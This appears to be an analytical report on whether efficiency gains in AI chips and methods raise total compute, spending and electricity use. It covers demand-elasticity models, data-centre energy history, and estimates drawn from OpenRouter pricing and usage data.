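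Showing that greater efficiency raised total consumption requires a comparison with what would have happened without the improvement, which reports about AI often leave out. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, calls rebound, the increase in use caused by greater efficiency, one of the best-supported mechanisms. It cites Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains. Meta's engineers attributed the rise to new uses that those gains had encouraged. Their account is plausible, but the company might have added many of the same uses anyway as its models improved.

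### Operations, dollars and joules after a tenfold improvement

The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Let h be the number of operations a dollar buys and a the number of tokens, at a fixed quality, that each operation produces. Both start at 1. Better chips raise h and better methods raise a. If providers sell tokens at cost, the price of a token is 1/(h × a), and if ε is the same at every price, the totals change as follows:

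tokens = (h × a)^ε

operations = tokens / a = h^ε × a^(ε − 1)

dollars = operations / h = (h × a)^(ε − 1)

The table gives each total, as a multiple of its starting value, after a tenfold gain in either chips or methods.

| ε | Tokens, either gain | Operations, better chips | Operations, better methods | Dollars, either gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
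| 1.4 | 25 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Cheaper hardware raises the number of operations whenever the elasticity of demand, ε, is above zero, because customers want more tokens and each token still takes as many operations as before. A better method reduces the operations needed per token, much as an improved blast furnace reduces the coal needed per ton of iron, so it raises total operations only if ε exceeds 1. If each token needs a tenth as many operations, for example, customers must buy more than ten times as many tokens for the total to rise. Better chips instead save dollars per operation, so the test for backfire from hardware is whether total spending rises.

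With an elasticity (ε) of 0.5, a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency more than triples the operations performed but cuts spending by about two-thirds. An analyst who uses the word "rebound" without naming the resource can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same event. An elasticity of exactly 1 describes a buyer with a fixed budget, such as a developer who spends $1 billion a year on computing regardless of the price per operation.

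In practice, chips and methods improve together. Earlier estimates put the gains at 49% a year for price-performance and about threefold a year for methods. Combined, these cut the price of a token of fixed quality about 4.5-fold each year. At those rates, operations grow if ε is above 0.73, and spending grows if ε is above 1. With ε at 0.5, operations would fall by 30% a year and spending by more than half. With ε at 1.4, operations would rise 2.7-fold a year and spending 1.8-fold.

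Electricity use also depends on energy efficiency, e:

joules = operations / e

If a tenfold gain in price-performance comes with a tenfold gain in energy efficiency, electricity use changes by the same factor as spending. If energy efficiency rises only fivefold, electricity use changes by a factor of 0.63, 2 or 5 at the three elasticities in the table. Electricity use then rises at any elasticity above 0.7, rather than above 1, so it can rise even when customers spend less.

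Epoch AI's trends show that this threshold is sensitive to how fast price-performance improves. Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year. If price-performance rises at the recent rate of 49% a year, better chips raise electricity use whenever ε is above 0.84. At the long-run rate of 30%, they do so only if ε is above about 1.3. Better methods cut the operations and energy per token by the same factor, so they reduce electricity use unless ε exceeds 1.

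### What can break the simple result?

Providers may keep part of the saving. Suppose computing costs fall tenfold but a provider cuts its token price only 3.2-fold. If ε is 1.4, customers buy five times as many tokens and pay 1.6 times as much in total, but the provider's spending on computing falls by half, even though demand is elastic. The size of such markups depends on competition and spare capacity. In the model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the token price includes a premium that grows as chips approach full use and a markup that grows with the provider's market share.

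Customers also pay for things other than tokens. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), on using AI models to evaluate work, argues that the relevant price is the total cost of a usable evaluation, including integration and human review. Suppose a company pays $1 to check a document, with 10 cents going to the model and 90 cents to a person who reviews the result. A tenfold fall in the model's price cuts the total only to 91 cents. Even if demand for checked documents has an elasticity of 1.4, the company checks just 14% more of them and spends 89% less on the model. An AI agent reliable enough to work without the reviewer would remove this limit, so better reliability could raise demand for tokens more than cheaper chips would.

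Demand may also saturate. The formulas assume the same elasticity at every price, but a customer who has automated the most valuable tasks may have little use for more tokens. If ε is 1.4 for the first 3.2-fold fall in price and 0.3 for a second 3.2-fold fall, the combined tenfold fall raises tokens about sevenfold and cuts spending by 29%. Efficiency gains can therefore raise total consumption for years and then stop doing so, even if hardware keeps improving at the same pace.

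Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that demand for computing has no saturation point in models that reason in many steps. Growth in earlier uses of computing, such as search and video streaming, slowed when markets matured or people had no more attention to give. A reasoning model can use extra computing for longer chains of thought and more checking, so its owner can always reinvest a saving. They expect such reinvestment to continue even if hardware becomes another 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times.

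That expectation requires demand to stay elastic, on average, across something like a 10,000-fold fall in price. If hardware gets 10 times cheaper and 10 times as energy-efficient, and software needs 1,000 times fewer operations, electricity use changes by a factor of 10,000^(ε − 1). At an elasticity of 0.9, electricity use falls by 60%, and at 1.1 it rises 2.5-fold. Wiesner and colleagues support the expectation by explaining why more computing improves results, but a customer will pay for a longer chain of thought only while the better answer is worth more than the extra tokens cost. They don't measure how many customers value it that much.

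If a provider cannot get more chips or power, its capacity determines how many operations it runs, whatever the elasticity of demand. Demand then affects only the price. Suppose a full data centre replaces its chips and can produce three times as many tokens. If ε is 0.5, the provider has to cut the price by a factor of nine to sell them all, and its revenue falls by two-thirds. If ε is 1.4, it has to cut the price only by a factor of 2.2, and its revenue rises by 37%. If customers were already queueing at the old price, it might sell the extra tokens without any cut. Consumption would then triple at a constant price, and the sales figures alone would not show how buyers respond to cheaper tokens.

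Better models also attract more demand at any given price. After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models with unusually little compute, many commentators predicted that developers would need fewer GPUs. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues the opposite, especially for methods that improve what AI can do. Such methods raise demand both by lowering the price of existing abilities and by creating new ones.

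The second effect is easy to mistake for a high elasticity. Suppose that prices fall tenfold while ε is 0.5, and that better models make customers want five times as many tokens at any given price. Purchases then rise about 16-fold and spending rises 1.6-fold. Anyone who attributed the whole increase to price would calculate an elasticity of 1.2 and predict backfire from the next price cut. But if the models did not improve, another tenfold cut would reduce spending by about two-thirds.

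### Two models with opposite answers

Two 2026 papers estimate the elasticity of demand for AI computing, one above 1 and the other below. Zhang and Zhang obtain 1.42 from a simulated market with four model providers and, at the start, 50 companies that build agents on the models and choose how complex to make them. Adding reasoning steps, memory and tools improves the product with diminishing returns, while the number of tokens per unit of output rises linearly with complexity. When tokens get cheaper, the companies both sell more and choose more complex designs.

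The total elasticity is therefore the sum of two parts:

ε = response of output to price + response of tokens per unit of output to price

If output alone has an elasticity of 0.5, the change in design must add more than 0.5 for spending to rise. The mechanism is realistic, since an agent uses far more tokens than a single question to a chatbot. Zhang and Zhang say that they prove the paradox "under general conditions", but they assume that companies respond to lower prices with sufficiently more complex designs, which is the point in dispute.

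The figure of 1.42 comes from a simulated 50% cut in the token price, which raises reasoning depth by 45%, memory by 38% and tool use by 25%. It depends on how the model relates complexity to token use and product improvement. Zhang and Zhang set an advanced agent's token use at ten times that of a simple prompt. Their calibration tables list no data on token purchases and no values for the parameters that govern how much complexity improves the product. The parameter labelled demand elasticity is 2.5, but it describes how readily customers switch between competing models. Zhang and Zhang vary that parameter and three others in 500 robustness runs and report the effects on market concentration, so the runs do not test the 1.42 figure.

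They define the elasticity as the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. Taken literally, that means a 50% price cut would raise token use by 71% and lower revenue by 14%, yet they report that revenue rises. They call the figure an arc elasticity, which economists usually calculate from the midpoint between the old and new values. On that definition, the same price cut would raise token use to about 2.8 times its original level and revenue by 40%, which agrees with their account.

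Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, assume a much weaker response. They added AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model, which researchers use for long-run energy and climate scenarios, and calculated electricity use as operations multiplied by joules per operation. They took a price elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7 from research on internet services and Bitcoin, used 0.7 as their main case, and also tried 1.2. They argue that the range is low because computing and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services.

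In Kim and colleagues' main case, which holds joules per operation constant, American AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030 and 830 in 2050. Changing the price elasticity moves electricity use by no more than 5%. Raising the income elasticity (the percentage rise in demand when income grows by 1%) from 2.5 to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity use by about 150%. They conclude that demand for AI computing responds weakly to price and strongly to income.

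Their experiment cannot support the first half of that conclusion. They chose the price elasticity, and they varied it in scenarios where computing did not become more efficient. Demand changed by 5% when they changed the elasticity by 0.5, which implies that the price moved by only about 10%. Almost any elasticity would seem unimportant over such a small price change. The price-performance of chips has recently improved by more than that every year. If the price fell tenfold, an elasticity of 1.2 would lead to more than three times as many operations as an elasticity of 0.7.

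In the main case, the number of operations also only doubles between 2030 and 2050, because electricity use doubles and joules per operation stay the same. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has recently doubled every seven months. Growth will surely slow before 2050, but a model in which demand follows national income is of little use for a period when companies are still adopting the technology.

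The next table applies the two papers' numbers to a tenfold gain in both price-performance and energy efficiency, with no change in methods.

| Elasticity | Source | Operations | Dollars and joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lowest value in Kim and colleagues | 1.6 times | 0.16 times |
| 0.7 | Main case in Kim and colleagues | 5.0 times | 0.50 times |
| 1.42 | Simulation by Zhang and Zhang | 26 times | 2.6 times |

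In both papers, cheaper chips raise the number of operations. The papers differ on whether spending and electricity use fall by at least half or rise 2.6-fold, and neither uses records of what customers bought as AI prices changed. According to *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, there is no known measurement of the elasticity of demand for matrix multiplication, and the nearest estimates, which fall on both sides of 1, are for rented cloud computers.

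## What happened to data-centre electricity use as computing became more efficient?

In 2018, the world's data centres did several times as much work as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity. This is the best historical evidence that more efficient computing doesn't have to raise total energy use. Data centres' electricity use has since more than doubled, from about 205 terawatt-hours in 2018 to about 485 in 2025, even though chips have kept improving. Much of the earlier saving came from filling idle servers and cutting waste in cooling, which operators can do only once.

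### Six times the work for 6% more electricity

In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) estimated how many machines data centres had installed and how much power each one drew, then added the electricity for cooling and other overhead. They measured work in compute instances, which are virtual computers running on physical servers. Koomey (2020), a co-author, summarised the results in a blog post, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, and the trade publication Data Center Knowledge reported how much of the electricity went to the computing equipment. The overhead row below is total electricity use minus the equipment's use.

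| | 2010 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute instances (2010 = 1) | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 times |
| Physical servers (2010 = 1) | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 times |
| Electricity for computing equipment | 92 TWh | 130 TWh | 1.41 times |
| Electricity for cooling and other overhead | 102 TWh | 75 TWh | 0.74 times |
| Total electricity | 194 TWh | 205 TWh | 1.06 times |

Each server hosted five times as many instances (virtual computers) in 2018 as in 2010, yet the equipment used only about 9% more electricity per server. An instance in 2018 probably did more arithmetic than one in 2010, so the number of operations may have grown more than 6.5-fold.

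The total stayed flat even though the computing equipment's own use rose 41%, because overhead fell. Engineers measure overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by its computing equipment's use. PUE fell from about 2.1 to 1.6 over the period. If it had stayed at 2.1, total use in 2018 would have been about 274 TWh.

If each instance had kept using as much electricity as in 2010, the total would have passed the 2018 figure of 205 TWh once the number of instances had grown by 6%. Efficiency therefore backfired, raising total electricity use, only if instances would otherwise have grown by less than 6% in eight years. Cheaper servers made some of the actual growth possible, but such slow growth without them is hard to believe when cloud computing, social media and video streaming were spreading around the world. Rebound may have been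 considerable, but it was very probably below 100%.

The level of electricity use is much less certain than the trend. For 2020, Masanet's group estimated 196 TWh and Hintemann's group about 400 TWh, according to *How much energy do data centers use?*, a blog post by a co-author of a review of 258 such estimates. This twofold gap is far larger than the 6% rise. The trend is more reliable because Masanet's group used the same method for both years, so many of their errors should cancel out.

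### Which savings could happen only once?

Servers waste most when they have little to do. Many older machines drew nearly full power even when idle, and small server rooms in company offices kept them idle most of the time. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimates data-centre electricity use for the US government, uses a simple rule for ordinary servers:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

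The table applies this rule to the laboratory's assumptions in Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, and its 2026 update. The last column shows the electricity a server uses per unit of work relative to the same server at full load.

| Site | Idle power, share of maximum | Utilisation | Electricity per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or in-house site, 2014 | 51% | 11% | 5.1 |
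| Very large ("hyperscale") site, 2014 | 51% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Hyperscale site, 2027 | 30% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Server that is always busy | any | 100% | 1.0 |

Moving work from a small site to a hyperscale one in 2014 cut its server electricity use to about a third, without better chips. Virtualisation, which lets many instances share a server, made this possible because one machine could serve customers who were busy at different times. Once the work is in a hyperscale site, lower idle power and slightly better utilisation save only another fifth. Even a fully utilised server would use only about a quarter less electricity for the same work than the hyperscale server of 2027.

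Smaller traditional data centres hosted 79% of the world's compute instances in 2010, but by 2018 cloud data centres already hosted 89% of them. The savings from cutting overhead are also limited, because PUE, the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, cannot fall below 1. PUE has levelled off at about 1.1 in the largest data centres, so cutting overhead further could reduce their electricity use by at most about 9%.

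Only the savings from better processors can recur. Electricity per computation in servers fell by a factor of four over the eight years, and later chips have continued the trend. In 2020 Koomey and his co-authors thought that the remaining efficiency measures could offset one more doubling of demand, if governments and companies kept pushing for them. The number of instances had been doubling about every three years, so even by that estimate the plateau in electricity use would have lasted only until about 2021.

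### Why the plateau ended

In the United States, the period of slow growth ended earlier. Data-centre electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, then grew very little from about 2010. Shehabi and colleagues date the end of slow growth to 2017, when the number of installed servers began to grow again and servers with GPUs became numerous enough to affect electricity use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates and extended them to 2030.

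| Year | US data centres | Share of US electricity | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | about 60 TWh a year | – | 2024 |
| 2018 | 76 TWh | 1.9% | 2024 |
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% | 2024 |
| 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7% | 2026 |
| 2028, projected | 325–580 TWh | 6.7–12.0% | 2024 |
| 2030, projected | 649 TWh (521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) | 2026 |

AI and ordinary servers both contributed to the rise in electricity use. American buyers installed about 3 million servers a year from the mid-2000s to 2016, and by 2022 they were installing more than 6.5 million, most of them without accelerators. Operators had probably used up much of the spare capacity in their existing machines. The typical maximum power draw of a server with two CPUs also rose, from 365 watts before 2014 to 600 watts in 2023.

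AI servers draw much more power per machine than CPU servers. A server with eight H100 GPUs is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. On the laboratory's assumptions, it averages about 6 kilowatts over a year of training, some 15 times as much as a two-CPU server at a hyperscale site. It does far more arithmetic per joule, but it runs models that nobody would have run on CPUs, so it mostly adds to electricity use instead of replacing older machines.

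The savings that produced the plateau were also largely unavailable for AI training. Training servers are already busy about 80% of the time, and the data centres that hold AI equipment had an average PUE of about 1.15 in 2024. Inference operators, by contrast, have to buy enough servers for the busiest hour, and industry experts told Smith and colleagues that utilisation at other times is low. The 2026 edition assumes that inference utilisation reaches only 20% by 2030, half the figure in the 2024 edition. If an inference server draws 70% of its rated power when working and 20% when idle, as the 2024 edition assumes for AI servers in general, it uses more than half of its electricity while waiting for requests. Raising utilisation from 20% to 80% would halve the electricity per unit of work. As with the earlier savings, operators can make this one only once, and nobody has published measurements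 that confirm the 20%.

Smith and colleagues conclude that growth in demand more than offsets gains in hardware efficiency. Their model adds up equipment and power, so it supports that conclusion about the totals, but it does not show how much of the demand resulted from the efficiency gains.

Data-centre electricity use has followed a similar path worldwide. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence*, note that the IEA's estimates began growing by about 12% a year in 2017. At that rate, the 205 TWh that Masanet and colleagues estimated for 2018 would have grown to about 405 TWh in 2024, close to the IEA's estimate.

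Data-centre electricity use then rose 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, while the world's total electricity demand grew 3%. Data centres built mainly for AI used 50% more than the year before. If use at the other sites did not fall, the AI-focused ones used at most about 210 TWh of the total, because 50% growth to any higher figure would have exceeded the 70 TWh increase across all data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in the same year. The two measures cover different equipment, and chips sold late in the year had little time to use electricity, but the gap suggests that electricity use grew much more slowly than computing capacity.

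The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in total in 2030, almost the same as the 945 TWh it projected a year earlier in *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*. To match the new projection, growth would have to slow to about 14% a year overall and about 25% a year at AI-focused sites, where use would triple. The IEA attributes the slowdown to shortages of chips, grid connections and capital.

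The two institutions disagree about the United States. Smith and colleagues' central figure of 649 TWh is about 50% above the roughly 430 TWh that the IEA projected for the country in 2025, although both add up equipment in much the same way. It would also be 68% of the IEA's world total, compared with 46% in 2024. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship. Those assumptions are unstable. Forecasters recently cut their estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, then raised their revenue estimates, because they now expect fewer but larger and more expensive chips.

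### Google's falling energy per prompt

In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 33 times less energy than a year earlier. That figure measures energy per prompt, however, and the total electricity use of Google's data centres kept rising.

The per-prompt figure covers the electricity used by the accelerators that answer a text prompt, the CPUs and memory of their host servers, spare machines that Google keeps running, and overhead such as cooling. It excludes model training and Google's other services, such as search, YouTube and its cloud business.

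The choice of the median also matters, because a small number of very demanding requests barely affects it. According to the IEA, video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Suppose that one request in a hundred uses 500 times as much energy as each of the other 99. The average request then uses about six times as much energy as the median one, and the demanding request accounts for 83% of the electricity. If such requests became more common while simple prompts used less energy, the median could fall as total use rose.

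Google's two figures do not show that efficiency caused the growth. Its electricity use might have risen for reasons unrelated to Gemini, and the company might have put Gemini into as many products if each prompt had used more electricity. Rottenberg and colleagues quote Google as saying that it may struggle to cut emissions because AI computing is becoming more energy-intensive and the company is expanding its infrastructure. This explanation is compatible with either view of rebound.

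The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If electricity for AI rose 50% in 2025 while each task of a given kind needed a tenth as much, then AI systems did about 15 times as much work, counted in tasks of constant difficulty. The main model providers reported three times as many active users, so each user would account for about five times as much work. This estimate is rough, since AI-focused data centres also train models, but it shows that more users alone cannot explain the rise in electricity use. People and companies are also giving AI systems much more demanding tasks.

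### Nvidia's ten terawatt-hours

Nvidia argues that accelerated computing saves energy. In the company's explainer, Merritt calculates that replacing every CPU-only server that runs AI with GPU systems would save 10 TWh a year, as much as 1.4 million homes use. The calculation appears to be based on the claim that GPUs are 20 times as energy-efficient for AI inference.

If so, the CPU servers must use about 10.5 TWh a year, and GPUs would do the same work with about 0.5 TWh. The saving doesn't depend much on the exact ratio. If GPUs were only 5 times as efficient, as in the strictest comparison for Google's first TPU, the saving would still be 8.4 TWh. So 10 TWh is a plausible estimate of the electricity saved on a fixed amount of work.

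But the amount of work would not stay fixed. If customers used the cheaper computing to run 10 times as much AI, the GPUs would use about 5 TWh, which would halve the saving. At 20 times as much, there would be no saving. The largest purchase on Nvidia's 2023 slide also saved no electricity.

Replacing a CPU server with a GPU server can also raise electricity use when there is little work to do. Under the Berkeley laboratory's assumptions, an idle server with eight H100s draws about 2 kilowatts, over three times the maximum for an ordinary two-CPU server. A company that moved a rarely used program onto its own GPU server would therefore use more electricity, unless other users shared the machine.

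Data centres' electricity use grew by about 70 TWh in 2025, so even the full saving of 10 TWh would equal less than two months of that growth. Most AI computing already runs on accelerators, and replacing the remaining CPU servers cannot offset the growth in the accelerators' electricity use.

### Does reasoning AI make efficiency useless?

Wiesner and colleagues argue that efficiency alone cannot stabilise the electricity use of reasoning models, because they expect the models' owners to reinvest every saving. Language models that learned only from human writing were limited by the supply of good text.

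Reasoning models can escape that limit by generating their own training data. During training they can attempt problems, have another model or a proof checker grade the answers, and learn from the results. Wiesner and colleagues add that chips and cooling are close to their physical limits, so electricity use will increasingly follow demand. As evidence that demand is accelerating, they cite xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs in Memphis and the stated aim of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

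The history supports only part of this. Wiesner and colleagues attribute the earlier plateau in electricity use partly to saturating demand, but compute instances grew 26% a year from 2010 to 2018, which does not look like saturation. Efficiency better explains the plateau, including large savings from idle servers and cooling that operators cannot repeat. The limits on further efficiency gains also look less severe than Wiesner and colleagues suggest, at least for software, since the IEA found in April 2026 that energy per task was still falling at least tenfold a year. Large building projects show that companies expect to use a lot of computing, but they don't show that efficiency caused this demand.

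Buyers and suppliers can run into limits long before the technology does. Wiesner and colleagues describe the required increases in computing as exponential. If each further improvement takes ten times as much computing, it will eventually cost more than it is worth for most tasks, however cheap an operation becomes. On the supply side, the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027, and says that the investment has become too large for companies to fund without outside capital. If electricity use at AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year, it would be 7.6 times as high in 2030 as in 2025, but the IEA's central projection is that it will triple.

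Better efficiency does not raise electricity use at a site that already draws all the power it can get, which counters the claim that efficiency causes the growth. It does not follow that efficiency will reduce electricity use, a hope Wiesner and colleagues set out to refute. The supply limits may also be temporary. The IEA sees a possibility of even faster growth after 2030, once manufacturers and grid operators have caught up with demand.

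Wiesner and colleagues therefore propose that governments could cap the electricity data centres may use for AI, or tax computing enough to cover its environmental cost. They also suggest reserving the heaviest uses for purposes such as medical research and climate modelling. A cap would limit total electricity use however large the rebound, and more efficient chips would let companies do more computing within it. The effect of a tax would be less predictable because it depends on how customers respond to prices, which has not been measured and is also why the rebound is uncertain.

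## What do prices and usage since 2023 show about demand for AI compute?

Since 2023, the price of AI output of a given quality has fallen steeply, and the number of tokens customers buy has multiplied. Estimates of how buyers respond to price over days or weeks put the elasticity near 1, which means a price cut leaves spending roughly unchanged. These estimates include customers who switched between sellers, so total demand probably responds less in the short run. It may respond more over several years, but models improved as prices fell, and researchers have not yet separated the two effects.

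### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, DeepSeek's unusually cheap models led many investors to expect that developers would need fewer GPUs. Nvidia's share price fell 17% in one session, a loss of about $590 billion in market value. Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) recounts that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!"

Chip sales kept rising, so any investors who sold Nvidia shares because they expected its sales to shrink were wrong. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from about $51 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

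That doesn't prove Nadella right, because nobody knows how many chips customers would have bought if models had stayed expensive. Models also improved a great deal over the same period, and developers started selling agents that write software. By earlier estimates, the price of a token of fixed quality fell about 4.5-fold a year. If Nvidia's revenue followed total spending on AI computing, and lower prices were the only cause of its growth, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.5. With an elasticity of 1.1, lower prices would have raised revenue by only 16%, and better models and other causes would have to account for a further 1.8-fold increase.

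Chip revenue is also a poor measure of how much computing people use. Chips last for years, so buyers mostly purchase new ones for the growth they expect. A company with 100 chips buys 20 more if it expects 20% growth and 40 more if it expects 40%. The second order is twice as large, but the company expects to use only 17% more computing than in the first case. Some chips also train future models, which will pay off only if there is demand for them later.

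### Different prices for the same model

A better test needs a price that changes while the product stays the same. Open-weight models come close, because many companies sell access to the same model at different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to estimate the elasticity of demand. Its price and usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many models. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed 651 models, sold by 90 companies. The paper also includes usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, but its elasticity estimates use only 32,539 OpenRouter records, each of which gives one company's sales of one open-weight model on one day.

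Their preferred equation has this form:

log(tokens) = −ε × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum text length + effect of the model on that day + usual popularity of that host for that model

The effect of the model on that day accounts for anything that changes demand at every host at once, such as a good review or a new rival, and the host's usual popularity accounts for lasting differences between hosts, such as a better reputation. The elasticity ε then depends on how a host's sales of a model change, compared with other hosts' sales of the same model, when its price changes relative to theirs. The table shows that the estimate rises as the comparison gets stricter.

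| What the comparison holds fixed | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on each day, and each host's usual popularity | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first row compares different models. Better models cost more and also attract more use, so this comparison understates how much use responds to price. The last row avoids this problem, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so a host that cuts its price could earn either more or less.

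The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts. Suppose five hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model, and one cuts its price by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.11, its sales rise by about 12 million tokens. If 8 million come from the other four hosts, customers are buying only 4 million more in total. If all five cut their prices by 10%, none can take customers from the others, so each gains only 4 million. The elasticity of demand for the model is then about 0.4, and every host's revenue falls. Some of the 4 million may come from other models, in which case demand for AI as a whole would respond even less. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results count against a Jevons effect in the short run.

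The estimate has other weaknesses. OpenRouter's software picks a host for customers who don't choose one, partly by price, so some of the measured response is automatic. But hosts may cut prices when they are losing customers, which would make the estimate too low. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and about half of their tokens go to programming, so a bank or a hospital might respond quite differently.

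The response could be larger over longer periods. A company has to find a use for a model, build software around it and change how people work, so a price cut may take a year or more to affect its purchases. Buyers were slow to switch to cheaper models. In 2025, open-weight models cost 87% less than proprietary ones with the same test scores, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 45% in August and was only 25% in December. Tunguz (2025), a technology investor, took their small and mostly steady share as a sign of weak price elasticity. By late September 2026, open-weight models had about 60% of the tokens and 26% of the spending, according to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026). But open-weight models had also improved by then, and customers who switch models do not necessarily buy more AI in total.

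Demirer and colleagues called the elasticity estimates preliminary in 2025, and they have not become firmer since. The 2026 journal version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter's data. Its abstract covers supply, prices, turnover and the differences between models, but not elasticity.

### A 90% price cut

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports the results of a much larger price change that OpenAI tried in the summer of 2026. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. So for most of the period, Luna cost 90% less than before and Terra 60% less, while Sol's price stayed the same.

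The first two columns of figures below come from OpenRouter. Spending is price multiplied by tokens, and the elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which tokens rose, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which price fell.

| Model | Price, against before | Tokens per day, against before | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.1 times | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.14 |
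| Terra | 0.4 times | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.88 |
| Sol | the same | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

Both discounts raised spending on the discounted model, but some of the extra use may have moved from elsewhere. The two models' combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while the share of other companies' models fell by 5.3 percentage points and that of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9. These shares don't measure how much existing work moved, because most other companies' token counts still rose. The half-price offer also gave customers who normally buy directly from OpenAI a reason to use OpenRouter. If half of Luna's extra tokens replaced tokens that customers would have bought elsewhere, new demand would account for only a 7.4-fold rise. The elasticity would then be 0.87, and a 90% price cut would reduce spending by about a quarter.

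Some of the rise may have been unrelated to price. When the half-price offer ended on 14 August, the price of both models doubled, though OpenAI's lower list prices remained. Over the next six days, customers used 1.38 times as many Terra and Luna tokens per day as during the offer, so an elasticity calculated from that change would have the wrong sign. The two models were less than six weeks old, and customers were probably still adopting them. The offers clearly mattered, however, because Sol, launched the same day as Terra and Luna, grew very little until it received its own 50% discount on 17 August. OpenRouter also reports that only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the offer kept using them in those six days, so a small number of large accounts must have driven the later growth.

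### How one assumption moves the estimate

Any estimate of total demand also depends on customers whom the data leave out. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, analysed 27 weeks of usage up to February 2026. Individual models almost never changed price, so Lisk grouped 53 of them into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheap ones. A group's average price does change, but partly because customers shift between the models in it.

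Lisk's method also requires the size of the whole market, including tokens that customers buy outside OpenRouter or decide not to buy. No record of this total exists, so Lisk assumed the market was twice as large as OpenRouter's observed sales and found an elasticity of 0.78. If the market is instead 1.5 times those sales, the estimate rises to 1.10. A 10% price cut would lower a product's revenue by about 2% under the first assumption and raise it by about 1% under the second.

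Lisk also finds that when a product's price rises, customers switch to products of the same kind, open-weight or proprietary, about 15 times as readily as to products of the other kind. This result barely depends on that assumption. A price war among sellers of open-weight models would therefore mostly move customers between those sellers. Like the estimate for individual hosts, Lisk's elasticity is for one product among many, so the elasticity for all products together would be lower under either assumption.

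### Why the totals give much higher figures

An elasticity calculated from total sales alone would be far larger. According to OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives, OpenRouter handled about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion in late September 2026, while the average price fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million tokens. udn's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026) relays a MarketWatch report that OpenRouter's tokens rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold in 2026, up to late November. The corporate card company Ramp tracks what American businesses pay AI developers. Its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that these businesses' AI spending rose 1.65% in October 2026 while the average price of a token fell 21%. The table fills in the missing quantities by arithmetic.

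| Data | Price per token | Tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, January 2025 to September 2026 | 0.18 times | 328 times | 60 times | 3.4 |
| OpenRouter, 2026 to late November | 0.17 times | 44 times | 7.6 times | 2.2 |
| Ramp, October 2026 | 0.79 times | 1.29 times | 1.02 times | 1.1 |

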